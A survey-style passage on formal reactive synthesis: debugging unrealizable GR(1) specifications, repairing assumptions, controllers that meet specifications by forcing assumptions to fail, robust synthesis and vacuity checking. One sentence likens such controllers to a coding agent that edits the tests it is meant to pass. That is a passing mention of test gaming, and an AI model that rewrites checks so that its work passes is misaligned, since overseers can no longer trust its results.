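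The next step is to extract a counterstrategy from the core. To win a GR(1) game, the environment must fulfil its fairness assumptions again and again while keeping the system, from some point on, away from at least one goal. The solver computes, in layers, the states from which the environment can do this. In the lowest layer, the environment can choose one goal and prevent the system from ever reaching it. In a higher layer, the system may reach the blocked goal, but the environment can then force play into a lower layer, where it may block a different goal. Play never returns to a higher layer, so the system can reach a blocked goal only a limited number of times.

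A printed counterstrategy may not convince a user who believes that a controller exists. Könighofer and colleagues let such a user play a game against the counterstrategy. The tool chooses the inputs according to the counterstrategy, the user chooses the outputs, and the user always loses. They hope that after losing a few times, the user will see why the controller they had imagined cannot work.

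LTLMoP turns this into a game on a map. The user clicks on a room to move the robot, and the tool blacks out forbidden rooms. Raman and Kress-Gazit demonstrate it with a smaller mission in the same house. The robot starts on the deck and must visit the porch infinitely often. It must not be in the kitchen while it senses a person, or in the living room while it senses fire, and the mission includes the assumption that it never senses a person and fire at once. The deck leads to the kitchen and the bedroom, the bedroom leads to the deck and the living room, and the robot can reach the porch only through the kitchen or the living room.

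The environment first shows a person, which closes the kitchen. The user moves the robot to the bedroom. The environment then removes the person and shows a fire, which closes the living room. When the user moves the robot back to the deck, the person reappears. After one round trip, it is fairly clear that the robot will never reach the porch.

The environment can win this game only by reacting to the robot's moves. At least one of the two sensors is off at every step, so a robot that knew all the sensor readings in advance could wait in the right room and leave when its way was clear. The two-client arbiter, by contrast, loses to one fixed input sequence. Könighofer and colleagues call such a sequence a countertrace, and search for one by tracking every state the game could be in after the inputs chosen so far. At each step they look for a next input that the counterstrategy permits in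 all of those states, and the search fails if there is none. Once the set of possible states repeats, the inputs form a loop and the countertrace is complete. The search can miss a countertrace that exists, but an exact method would take exponentially more work.

### What the evaluations measured

Könighofer and colleagues tested their method on two specifications, the AMBA arbiter and a buffer that connects several senders to two receivers. They made each one unrealizable by removing a fairness assumption or by adding a fairness guarantee or a restriction on the system's steps. The faulty versions ranged from 90 formulas over 22 signals to 6,004 formulas over 218 signals. The table illustrates the range with four of the results. Its last two columns describe a graph of every position that can arise in the game against the counterstrategy.

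| Faulty specification | Core, one guarantee at a time | Core, delta debugging | Graph, full specification | Graph, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 6 masters, assumption removed | 7,431 s | 33 s | 267 | 29 |
| Arbiter, 6 masters, fairness guarantee added | 6,958 s | 18 s | 715 | 5 |
| Arbiter, 6 masters, step restriction added | 11,170 s | 72 s | 683 | 43 |
| Buffer, 40 senders, fairness guarantee added | 165 s | 1,317 s | 176 | 9 |

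On average, the core contained 85% fewer formulas than the full specification. The search found a countertrace for about 80% of the full specifications and for every core. Delta debugging was usually much faster than the simple method, but not for the buffer with an added fairness guarantee. With 100 senders, delta debugging had not finished after 40,000 seconds, while the simple method took 4,205 seconds.

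The longer journal version, *Debugging Formal Specifications* by Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, used thirty faulty specifications and found countertraces somewhat less often, for 60% of the full specifications and 80% of the cores. The cores were about 90% smaller than the originals.

These figures show that the tools can reduce a large specification to a small conflict, but they are weaker evidence about whether people then understand it. Könighofer and colleagues planted all the faults themselves, and a planted fault usually consists of one formula too many or too few, whereas a real one may be spread over several formulas. In 2009 they planned to test real mistakes next, but the journal version still uses planted ones. They also found countertraces much easier to understand than counterstrategies, but they call this a subjective impression. Raman and Kress-Gazit illustrate their tool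 with examples and report no measurements of this kind.

### Which requirement should give way?

A core shows which guarantees conflict, but a repair has to resolve every core. The journal version therefore adds a diagnosis step, which looks for the smallest sets of guarantees that the user could weaken to make the specification realizable. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this step with a controller that decides when two philosophers may eat. The philosophers must not eat at the same time, and neither may stay hungry forever. An input tells the controller whether the food is poisoned, and the specification assumes that the food is either always poisoned or never poisoned.

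This specification is realizable, but in a simulation a philosopher eats poisoned food. The user corrects the simulated trace, and the tool converts the correction into a new guarantee that nobody eats if the food is always poisoned. The new guarantee makes the specification unrealizable, because if the food is poisoned and a philosopher remains hungry, the controller must either let the philosopher starve or serve the poison.

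According to the diagnosis, the user can repair the specification by weakening either the rule against poison or both rules against hunger. The two repairs are equally good for realizability. Könighofer and colleagues prefer to suspend the hunger rules while the food is poisoned, and they are right, but nothing in the formulas supports that choice. They say that a tool cannot determine the best repair, because that depends on what the designer intended.

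A suggested repair can also succeed for a bad reason. In a larger example, Könighofer and colleagues add an invented requirement to the specification of the arbiter for two masters, which makes the specification unrealizable. The diagnosis finds exactly two guarantees that could each be weakened alone to restore realizability. One is the fairness guarantee for Master 1, and the other appears to be part of the automaton that encodes assumption A1, about locked bursts. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the second guarantee belongs to the core only because the arbiter could otherwise force a violation of an assumption. If a user deleted this guarantee, the specification would become realizable, but the arbiter could win by breaking that assumption.

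The philosophers' specification also becomes realizable, with all its guarantees unchanged, if we assume that the food is never poisoned. Könighofer and colleagues exclude assumptions from their diagnosis because replacing any assumption with a formula that is always false makes every specification realizable. A search for assumptions that could be changed would therefore return all of them.

### Repair by adding assumptions

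Other researchers nevertheless tried to compute useful assumptions, because a specification is often unrealizable only for want of something true about the environment that its author forgot to state. In 2008, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann proposed deriving the missing assumption from the game. As Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe it, the tool removes as few of the environment's moves as possible from the game graph, then imposes fairness conditions on some of the remaining moves. The resulting assumption is as weak as possible, but it is an automaton. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that such an automaton may have no LTL equivalent and can be hard for a user to understand.

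In 2011, Li, Dworkin and Seshia published a method that produces short formulas instead. The user supplies templates with gaps for variables, and the tool fills the gaps until it finds a formula that is true of the counterstrategy, then adds its negation as an assumption. For example, if the counterstrategy keeps a slave from ever being ready again, the tool can add the assumption that the slave is ready infinitely often. The method depends on the user to think of suitable templates.

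Alur and colleagues derive the templates from the counterstrategy. Their tool treats it as a graph and looks for properties that all its runs share, such as a state that every run visits or a group of states in which every run eventually remains. It replaces the states in each property with the input values the environment chooses there, using only variables the user has selected, and negates the result to get a candidate assumption. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, adds one of the remaining candidates to the specification and checks realizability again. If the specification is still unrealizable, the tool computes a new counterstrategy and repeats these steps, up to a number of rounds the user sets.

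The robot trapped between the deck and the bedroom is a convenient example. After the start, the counterstrategy has one state with a person and one with a fire. Every run remains in these two states, so exactly one sensor is on from then on. The mission already assumes that both are never on together, and the negation therefore amounts to

GF(¬person ∧ ¬fire)

which says that the robot infinitely often senses neither a person nor a fire. Every run also visits the state with a person. Negating that gives, under the same assumption,

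G ¬person

which says that the robot never senses a person.

Either assumption makes the mission realizable. With GF(¬person ∧ ¬fire), the robot can wait on the deck until both sensors are off, then enter the kitchen and continue to the porch. With G ¬person, it can go through the kitchen immediately. The first assumption is plausible, because fires burn out and people move around. The second also passes the realizability check, but it is false in any house where the rule about people matters, and once a person appears, the specification permits any behaviour.

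The even weaker assumption GF ¬person would be enough, because the robot could wait on the deck until it senses nobody and then go through the kitchen, even if there is a fire. The procedure cannot generate this formula from this counterstrategy, because it generates only assumptions that every run of the counterstrategy violates. Only the runs in which the robot eventually stays on the deck violate GF ¬person. When the robot keeps moving back and forth, the person disappears again and again, so those runs satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that their tool finds the weakest candidates of a given form, but the result covers only the kind of formulas the tool searches.

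### True and false repairs in published examples

Alur and colleagues tested their tool on the three-floor lift specification, which is unrealizable because the environment can win by never pressing a button. The tool generated three candidate assumptions and rejected one as inconsistent. Of the remaining two, Alur and colleagues recommend the assumption that someone presses a button infinitely often, which is reasonable for a lift in use. The other is that whenever no button is on, one is on at the next step, which is false if no button is on for two steps in a row.

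They also deleted GF HREADY from the AMBA specification, so in this case the missing assumption was known. The tool recovered it after generating five candidates from one counterstrategy. It also produced two alternatives. One adds to GF HREADY a rule that the slave must be ready whenever both masters are requesting locked access. GF HREADY alone is enough for realizability, and a real slave that was busy at such a moment would violate the added rule and release the arbiter from all its guarantees. The other alternative implies that Master 0 never requests the bus after the first step, which is false of any system in which Master 0 keeps using the bus.

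The good repair was easy to recognize in both examples, but this is harder when the search needs more than one round. Alur and colleagues borrow an example from Li and colleagues in which a system receives request and clear signals and issues grants. The system must answer every request, may not grant in the step after a clear or another grant, may not mark anything as valid during a clear, and must issue a valid grant infinitely often. The environment wins by keeping both inputs on. The tool first proposes assuming that the request signal is off infinitely often, but the environment still wins by leaving the clear signal on.

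Further rounds produce several complete repairs. Two of them combine formulas that look harmless separately but together mean that the environment never uses the clear signal after the first step. A third requires that the request is off infinitely often, and that whenever it is off, the clear signal is off at that step and the next. This works because a valid grant needs two consecutive steps without a clear. But it relies on a connection between requests and clears that is not in the original specification, and only someone who knows the device can say whether that connection exists.

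*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* objects that the earlier tools leave too much to the user, who has to guess the cause of the failure when choosing templates or variables. A wrong guess often leads to repairs that "needlessly over-constrain the environment". The paper's tool computes an interpolant from an unrealizable core and the counterstrategy. An interpolant of two contradictory formulas is a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only variables that occur in both. Here it expresses what the environment does to make the core's guarantees impossible, and its negation supplies the candidate assumptions.

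The paper reports that its tool finds weaker assumptions than earlier tools do and repairs some specifications that they could not. The assumptions it finds may still be false, even though it does not rely on a guess from the user. The tool works only from the specification and the counterstrategy, and neither contains evidence of how the real environment behaves.

### Assumptions that hide another fault

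In Raman and Kress-Gazit's other main example, a robot plays hide-and-seek and is always counting, seeking or hiding. A whistle tells it to stop counting and start seeking, finding the other player tells it to hide, and being found tells it to count again. The mission is unrealizable because the environment can report that the robot has found the other player while the robot is still counting. The robot then has to start hiding, but only a whistle can stop it from counting, and it may not do both. In the interactive game, LTLMoP reports "Checkmate" after the environment's first move.

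Raman and Kress-Gazit repair the mission by adding three assumptions. While the robot is counting, it does not find the other player and nobody finds it. While it is seeking, nobody finds it and nobody whistles. While it is hiding, it hears no whistle and does not find anyone. These assumptions hold if the players follow the rules and the sensors make no mistakes, but a second whistle blast during the search would violate the second assumption.

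The published mission also contains a slip. The English rule that should stop the robot from counting and seeking at the same time reads "not been_found or not seeking", which names a sensor instead of the counting role. The formula printed beside it is correct, so the slip is probably only in the text. Taken literally, the English rule would create a second deadlock, because the environment could report that the robot had been found while it was seeking. The added assumptions rule out that report, so the repaired mission would be realizable even with the wrong rule, and a user relying on the realizability check would no longer have a reason to look for the mistake.

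The designer can avoid the added assumptions by changing the rules for switching roles. The robot should start searching at a whistle only if it is counting, respond to finding the other player only if it is seeking, and respond to being found only if it is hiding. Stray signals then have no effect, so the robot can follow its rules whatever the environment does. A tool that repairs specifications only by adding assumptions cannot produce this repair.

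## When assumptions are broken by the controller or by the world

An added assumption can make a robot's mission realizable, but it also lets the controller satisfy the specification by making the assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. A coding agent does something similar when it edits the tests it is supposed to pass.

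### A robot that blocks its own door

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that can keep a door shut by standing next to it. A small version of the example has one input, open, and two outputs, block and deliver. The specification has two assumptions and two guarantees:

- assumption: GF open, the door is open infinitely often;
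- assumption: G(block → X ¬open), if the robot blocks the door, the door is shut at the next step;
- guarantee: GF deliver, the robot delivers infinitely often;
- guarantee: G(deliver → (open ∧ ¬block)), it delivers only through an open door that it is not blocking.

A sensible robot stays clear of the door and delivers whenever it is open. But a robot that blocks the door at every step and never delivers anything also satisfies the specification. If the door stays shut from the second step on, the first assumption fails, and if it opens anyway, the second fails. Either way, the specification no longer requires the robot to deliver.

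Adding the guarantee GF ¬block, that the robot leaves the door infinitely often, does not rule out blocking the door forever. A robot that does this violates the new guarantee, but it also makes the assumption GF open false, so it doesn't have to satisfy either guarantee. The designer can fix this by replacing the assumption with GF(open ∨ block). A robot that blocks forever then makes the assumption true, so it has to deliver, which it can't do through a shut door. Ehlers and colleagues consider a correction of this kind but object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that writing an exception for each would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

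Synthesis tools tend to return uncooperative controllers even when better ones exist. The GR(1) algorithm finds winning positions in rounds, and the controller gives priority to moves that the algorithm found early. A position where the environment has no legal move counts as won immediately, so the algorithm may find it before a path to the goal. The algorithm also lets the controller wait for an assumption to come true even if the controller is preventing it, as when a robot waits for a door to open while holding it shut.

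In the paper's main example, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle. When the two are in adjacent cells, neither may move towards the other. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if it has been next to the robot for a long time. If the obstacle is in a corner, the synthesized robot often goes there and traps it instead of continuing its patrol. The robot heads for its goal only when it is already very close to that goal.

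### Testing for well-separation

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the term well-separated in 2010 for specifications without this loophole. Let A be the conjunction of all the assumptions. The specification is well-separated if, from every position that play can reach while the environment follows its rules, the environment has a strategy that makes A true whatever the system does. Since one player always has a winning strategy in these games, a tool can test this by replacing the guarantees with false. If some controller realizes A → false, it can force the environment to break an assumption, as the robot that always blocks the door does.

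Maoz and Ringert distinguish between cases of the flaw, and their tools compute a strategy the controller can use to force a violation. The tools also find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. In the door example the core contains both assumptions, because the environment could satisfy either one alone. Without the blocking rule it could open the door at any time, and without GF open it could leave the door shut forever. Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications and concluded that the flaw is common.

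The controller can force a violation through a livelock or a deadlock. The blocked door is a livelock, because play continues forever but the door never opens. The robot can force a deadlock if the designer instead assumes that a shut door always opens at the next step, G(¬open → X open). If the robot blocks the door at the first two steps, the door is shut at the second step and would have to be both open and shut at the third. The environment then has no legal input and loses at once.

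A specification that fails the test may still produce a good controller, since the tool may happen to return the sensible robot. Passing the test does not show that the assumptions hold in the real environment.

### Strict realizability

GR(1) tools don't use the plain implication from assumptions to guarantees. They use a stricter condition, called strict realizability, which treats rules about single steps differently from liveness goals:

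(θe → θs) ∧ (θe → G(H ρe → ρs)) ∧ ((θe ∧ G ρe) → (⋀ GF Je → ⋀ GF Js))

Here e and s stand for environment and system. θ stands for the initial conditions, ρ for the single-step rules, and each J for something that should happen infinitely often. H ρe means that the environment has kept its single-step rules so far. The middle part therefore requires the system to keep its own single-step rules for as long as the environment does, even if a liveness assumption will fail later.

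Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that receives requests r and issues grants g. They assume that requests arrive infinitely often and that the environment never repeats a request before a grant. The guarantee is G(r → X g), a grant one step after each request. Under the plain implication, a system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. The environment cannot make a second request without a grant, so the requests stop and the first assumption fails. Strict realizability rules this out, because the system breaks a single-step rule while the environment has kept all of its single-step rules.

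If the guarantee is G(r → F g), with no deadline, the system can again refuse every request. It never visibly breaks the guarantee, because a grant could always come later. The blocked door has the same problem, since strict realizability stops the robot from delivering through a shut door but does not make it deliver. A designer who wants the protection has to state the requirement as a single-step rule. G ¬block would work, although it also forbids the robot from standing near the door even briefly.

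### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

Another solution is to keep the specification and change which controllers are acceptable. Ehlers and colleagues call a controller cooperative if, at every point in every run, the run can still continue in a way that satisfies all the assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) imposes much the same condition for liveness assumptions and calls it non-conflictingness. The robot that always blocks the door violates both conditions at its first step.

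No additional LTL guarantee can express this condition, because it concerns all of a controller's runs together. Suppose the robot has a bell that people can ring. One controller blocks the door until someone rings and then moves away for good, and another always blocks the door. If nobody ever rings, the two controllers produce the same sequence of inputs and outputs, but only the first leaves the environment a way to open the door.

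Majumdar and colleagues test their algorithm on a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the outer columns, so the only passage between rows is in the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, and the specification assumes that a moving obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often. The standard algorithm, in the synthesis tool Slugs, returns a strategy in which the robot blocks the passage permanently if the obstacle does not move at once. If the obstacle goes through first, the robot stays in the lower left corner forever, so the obstacle can never return there.

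They then enlarged the maze. In a second series of tests, they let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. The table lists how many states each controller has and how long it took to compute.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard, blocking possible | New, blocking possible | Standard, blocking impossible | New, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
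| 3 × 2 | 10, under 1 s | 46, under 1 s | 35, under 1 s | 50, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64, 21 s | 5,799, 201 s | 3,926, 37 s | 6,000, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397, under 1 s | 14,259, 32 s | 4,938, 2 s | 15,465, 54 s |

Whenever blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked. These controllers were also much smaller than the non-blocking ones, so a designer who compared tools by speed or controller size would prefer the tool that produced useless controllers. The new algorithm is slower, though it has the same asymptotic worst-case complexity. Ehlers and colleagues found a similar slowdown in a 32-by-32 maze, where checking for a cooperative controller took 454.5 seconds, against 24.5 seconds for the ordinary check.

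The condition requires only that the environment has some way to meet its assumptions, which the real environment may be unable to use. The robot with the bell is acceptable even if nobody knows the bell exists. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an obstacle that has to return to its starting corner to recharge before it can go on. Their robot leaves the way forward open but blocks the way back, so the obstacle gets stuck.

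A specification may also have no controller that meets the condition. Nicolás D'Ippolito and colleagues had earlier proposed a weaker requirement. As Bloem and colleagues summarize it, a "best effort" controller may make the assumptions fail only where every controller that achieves the guarantees would have to do so. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions. It also gives quick tests for spotting specifications that are not well-separated.

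### Assumptions that the world breaks

An assumption can also fail without any help from the controller, simply because it is false. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift robot with a distance sensor. Its specification assumed that the sensor would be clear one step after the forklift turned:

G(turning → X(sense = CLEAR))

The developers inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong with it. When they ran it, the forklift turned in a corner of the room and stopped, because a 90-degree turn in a corner leaves it facing another wall.

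A weaker assumption, that the sensor would eventually be clear after a turn, would have solved this problem but led to another. When something blocked its way, the forklift turned once, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear. Waiting would work if the assumption were true, but a wall never disappears, and the controller cannot detect that by waiting. The developers found the assumption they needed too complicated to write in GR(1).

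The first assumption was about a single step, so a controller could have detected that it was false. But strict realizability places no further obligations on the system once H ρe is false. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 100th plane arrives, the specification allows the system to stop serving every plane. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be far better, but the specification treats all three responses as equally acceptable.

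### Four goals for handling assumptions

Bloem and colleagues conclude that correctness, in the usual sense, is only one of four goals a designer should have for a controller. They review the known methods against all four and argue that each falls short on at least one.

| Goal | What the controller should do | Main methods reviewed | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be Correct | Meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold | Ordinary synthesis | Treats a broken assumption as being as good as a met guarantee |
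| Don't be Lazy | Meet the guarantees as well as possible even when assumptions fail | Robust and error-resilient synthesis | Plan only for the worst case |
| Never Give Up | Keep trying when success depends on the environment | Best-effort strategies, handover to a human operator | Do not limit the damage in the worst case; a human may not be available |
| Cooperate | Allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions | Synthesis of several components together | May have no solution, or may need the other components to follow a proposed strategy |

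The second and third goals are easy to confuse. A controller is lazy if it could still enforce the guarantees after an assumption fails but does not. It gives up if it stops trying because it cannot enforce them, even though the environment might let it succeed. Bloem and colleagues illustrate giving up with the goal GF(o ∧ X i), where o is an output and i an input. No controller can enforce this goal, because the environment can leave i off forever. But a controller that turns o on as often as possible will succeed in many environments, while one that never turns it on is certain to fail. Ordinary synthesis produces neither controller and only reports that the specification is unrealizable.

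The cooperative controllers of 2015 and 2019 meet the first and fourth goals but do not guard against laziness. Both algorithms solve games in which the environment can make only legal moves, so they do not cover the case where the environment breaks a single-step rule. Bloem and colleagues suspect that no perfect method exists, because the right balance may depend strongly on the application.

### Tolerating broken assumptions

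Robust synthesis requires that small violations of the assumptions lead only to small violations of the guarantees. Suppose an arbiter must grant every request immediately and never grant two at once, and its designer assumes that two requests never arrive together. If two do, the arbiter has to break a guarantee at that step. It could serve one client and then carry on normally, or it could stop serving anyone and break a guarantee at every later request. Robust synthesis rules out the second behavior by limiting the ratio of steps that violate a guarantee to steps that violate an assumption.

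Violations of liveness assumptions can't be counted, because there is no single step at which such an assumption can be seen to fail. Some methods therefore assume that the liveness assumptions hold and tolerate only violations of single-step rules. If the environment breaks those rules finitely often, the system may break its own only finitely often. The system can't know which of the environment's violations is the last, so it has to recover after each one.

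In 2014, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu proposed a stronger requirement that covers fewer cases. Their k-resilient controllers meet every guarantee without exception, as long as the environment breaks single-step assumptions at most k times between violation-free periods long enough for the controller to recover. Often a controller can tolerate more violations of one assumption only by tolerating fewer of another, so the method lists all the best combinations and lets the designer choose.

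A related method adds recovery transitions to an already synthesized controller wherever it can still meet its guarantees after a violation. This leaves the controller's normal behaviour unchanged, whereas a k-resilient controller's normal behaviour already accounts for possible violations. It may, for example, avoid positions where a single violation would make its guarantees impossible to meet. Neither method helps with violations beyond those it was built to tolerate, so a forklift facing a permanent wall would still need a different assumption.

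### Changing the specification after a violation

In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start with a realizable specification and a record of behaviour that broke one of its assumptions. They look for a new specification that allows the observed behaviour, weakens the guarantees as little as possible and is still realizable.

One of their examples is a mine pump. The controller must pump when the water is high and must not pump when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but then they do. A simple repair deletes the broken assumption and then as few guarantees as necessary, in this case one of the two pumping rules. The synthesized controller then keeps the pump running even when there is methane if the methane rule was deleted, or never pumps if the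 water rule was.

Weakening a formula often preserves more than deleting it. The rule G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → pump) still requires the pump to run when the water is high, except when there is methane. Georgescu and colleagues' program searches for such changes automatically. It can add a condition to a rule's trigger, add an alternative to the required response, or let the response come eventually instead of immediately. If the result is unrealizable, the program extracts plays from a counterstrategy, weakens the guarantees those plays violate, and repeats until a controller exists.

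When several repairs are possible, they prefer stronger guarantees, which is uncontroversial, but they also prefer stronger assumptions, whereas most earlier work favours the weakest assumptions that are sufficient. They argue that one observed violation is little evidence of what else the environment might do. A program that weakens an assumption too far in one direction may have to weaken it again in another, and the combined result may be so weak that some guarantees must be dropped. But a stronger assumption is more likely to fail next, and when it does, the old controller may do anything until a new specification is ready.

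They compared their search with simple deletion on five small specifications: an arbiter, a lift, the mine pump and two sets of traffic lights. In every case, the search ended with a single specification that ranked above the results of deletion. They report that the search kept every original guarantee in all five cases, while deletion lost some of them in three.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because the ranking is based only on the logical strength of the formulas, not on whether the controller can break the new assumptions. When high water and methane occur together, the two original pumping rules contradict each other, whatever the assumptions. A specification that keeps both rules and allows this situation is realizable only if the controller can avoid the situation or break an assumption when it arises.

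The arbiter example has a similar problem. The original specification assumes that access is always on, but in the observed behaviour it is off. Georgescu and colleagues mention two repairs that keep all the guarantees. One assumes GF a, and the other assumes G((g1 ∨ g2) → a), meaning that access is off only when neither client holds a grant. The second is logically equivalent to the guarantee φ3, that the arbiter grants nothing while access is off. If access stays off while a client waits, an arbiter that reads a before it answers can win only by issuing a grant anyway, which violates both φ3 and the assumption.

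The search is also slow. For the mine pump, it went through 4,571 candidate specifications, 3,762 of them realizable, before returning one. Georgescu and colleagues say this rules out using the method while a system is running. For now, engineers would have to predict which assumptions might fail and prepare the new specifications in advance.

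## Vacuous specifications in hardware verification and synthesis

The robot that blocks its own door satisfies its specification without having to deliver anything. Hardware engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1990s, when they began to check circuits with model checkers. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about a fifth of the specifications for a new design typically passed vacuously when they first ran the checker, meaning that part of the formula had no effect on the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote their remark that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment.

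The figure is the engineers' own estimate, from one company. It also comes from model checking, where a tool tests whether an existing design satisfies each formula, so it does not measure how often specifications written for synthesis have the same fault.

### Replacing part of a formula

The standard example is G(req → F grant), which means that a grant eventually follows every request. A circuit that never receives a request satisfies this formula whatever it does with its grants. Beer and colleagues generalized this example: a circuit satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula contains a subformula that an engineer could replace with any other and the circuit would still satisfy the result.

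A tool only has to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and Ball and Kupferman explain how to pick it in *Vacuity in Testing*. The formula is equivalent to G(¬req ∨ F grant). Since grant is under no negation, its hardest replacement is false. The result, G ¬req, holds only if no request ever arrives. Since req is under one negation, its hardest replacement is true, which gives GF grant. An arbiter that alternates grants forever regardless of its inputs satisfies GF grant, so it satisfies the original formula vacuously.

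Checking each part of the formula therefore takes one more run of the model checker. If the circuit fails the harder formula, the checker returns an execution that shows the failure. For G ¬req, this execution contains a request and a later grant. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls it an interesting witness, and an engineer can read it to see how the circuit satisfies the property non-vacuously.

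Vacuity is harder to check when a formula mentions a signal more than once. For example, (wait ∧ busy) ∨ (wait ∧ ¬busy) means the same as wait, so busy has no effect, but replacing only one of its occurrences changes the formula. The tool has to replace both with the same thing, and neither true nor false makes both parts hardest to satisfy. Later definitions replace the signal with a new one that can take any value at each step. Earlier ones allowed only replacements built from the circuit's own signals, so adding an unrelated signal could change the result. If p is a circuit's only signal and is always on, every formula built from it keeps the same value forever, so the circuit satisfies G(p → X p) vacuously. If we add an unrelated signal that switches on and off, the circuit no longer satisfies the formula vacuously, although p behaves as before. Gurfinkel and Chechik argue that a sound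 definition should not depend on such additions.

Some vacuous passes may not be worth an engineer's time. *Vacuity in practice* (2015) checks only for an extension of antecedent failure (where the triggering condition never occurs) and reports that this kind of vacuity always indicated a problem. The need for a narrower definition suggests that the broader ones had also flagged harmless formulas.

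Tests can pass vacuously even when the circuit has no fault. If none of the tests contains a request, they all satisfy G ¬req as well as the real specification. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity. It means either that the circuit itself satisfies the specification vacuously or that the engineer needs more tests.

### Checking a specification before a design exists

A user of synthesis has no circuit to check at first, only formulas. In 2008, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, adapted the definition to this situation. A formula is inherently vacuous if replacing one of its subformulas with a freely varying signal x leaves its meaning unchanged. Their example is

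G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

Busy is either on or off at every step, so the formula requires infinitely many grants regardless of busy and is equivalent to GF grant.

One could also call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree, although this one might seem to include more formulas because a different subformula could fail to matter in each system. If each subformula matters in at least one system that satisfies the formula, one can combine these systems into a single system that can start as any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula non-vacuously because every subformula matters in it.

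The first definition also leads to an algorithm. Replacing a subformula ψ of a formula φ with a freely varying signal x gives a new formula, φ[ψ ← x], which can only be harder to satisfy. The new formula therefore always implies φ, and the tool only has to test whether φ implies the new formula. It does this by checking whether φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x] is satisfiable. If it is not, ψ has no effect. The check is therefore in the same complexity class as LTL satisfiability.

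Fisman and colleagues let the user vary the definition in four ways.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What to replace | One occurrence, or all occurrences together | In (wait ∧ busy) ∨ (wait ∧ ¬busy), only replacing both occurrences shows that busy has no effect |
| Which systems to consider | Any system, or controllers that must accept every input | If r is an input, g ∨ X r requires a controller to turn on g at once, because it cannot know the next r |
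| What must stay the same | The meaning, or only realizability | G(r1 → F g1) can be strengthened to GF g1, which is still realizable |
| Direction of the change | Harder to satisfy, or easier | In F grant ∧ X grant, replacing F grant with true changes nothing |

Their example for controllers, [G(busy → F(grant ∧ ¬busy))] ∨ GF grant, where busy is an input, does not work. They argue that no controller can guarantee the left half, since busy may stay on forever, and that the formula therefore reduces to GF grant. But a controller can grant nothing until busy first comes on and then grant at every step. If busy never comes on, the left half holds, and otherwise the right half does. This controller satisfies the formula but not GF grant, so the formula does not reduce to GF grant.

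If a change only has to preserve realizability, the check flags φ1 and φ2 for the two-client arbiter without an access signal, because alternating grants satisfies GF g1 and GF g2. Neither guarantee contains a mistake, but the flags show the designer that a synthesis tool could produce an arbiter that ignores the requests.

### Vacuity in GR(1)

In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) adapt these ideas to GR(1), the form that most practical tools use. They detect vacuous elements, such as an assumption or guarantee that the rest of the specification makes redundant, and vacuous domain values, which a variable can never take. Both checks use a reduction to LTL satisfiability tailored to GR(1). To help the user find the cause, they also compute a vacuity core, a small part of the specification that accounts for the redundancy. On benchmarks from the literature,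 vacuities were common, and removing vacuous elements could significantly shorten synthesis.

Synthesis from specifications with integer variables can benefit from a similar check. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) gives examples in which some requirements contradict or imply others through arithmetic. Building the game hides these relationships, which are then hard for a solver to recover.

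A redundant guarantee can be a sign of a bad assumption. One repair that Georgescu and colleagues suggested for the arbiter assumes that no grant occurs while access is off, which is exactly what the guarantee φ3 requires. φ3 then holds whenever the assumptions do, so under the plain implication it no longer restricts the arbiter. A check for guarantees that follow from the assumptions would flag φ3 and could help the designer identify the faulty repair. Contradictory assumptions, like those behind the fire-fighting robot's empty controller, make every guarantee redundant.

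An assumption can also be unnecessary without being vacuous. The AMBA arbiter is realizable without assumption A3, that a master requesting a lock also requests the bus. But A3 excludes behaviour that the other assumptions allow, so a tool that looks for parts of a specification that don't affect its meaning would not report it.

### Mistakes and deliberate redundancy

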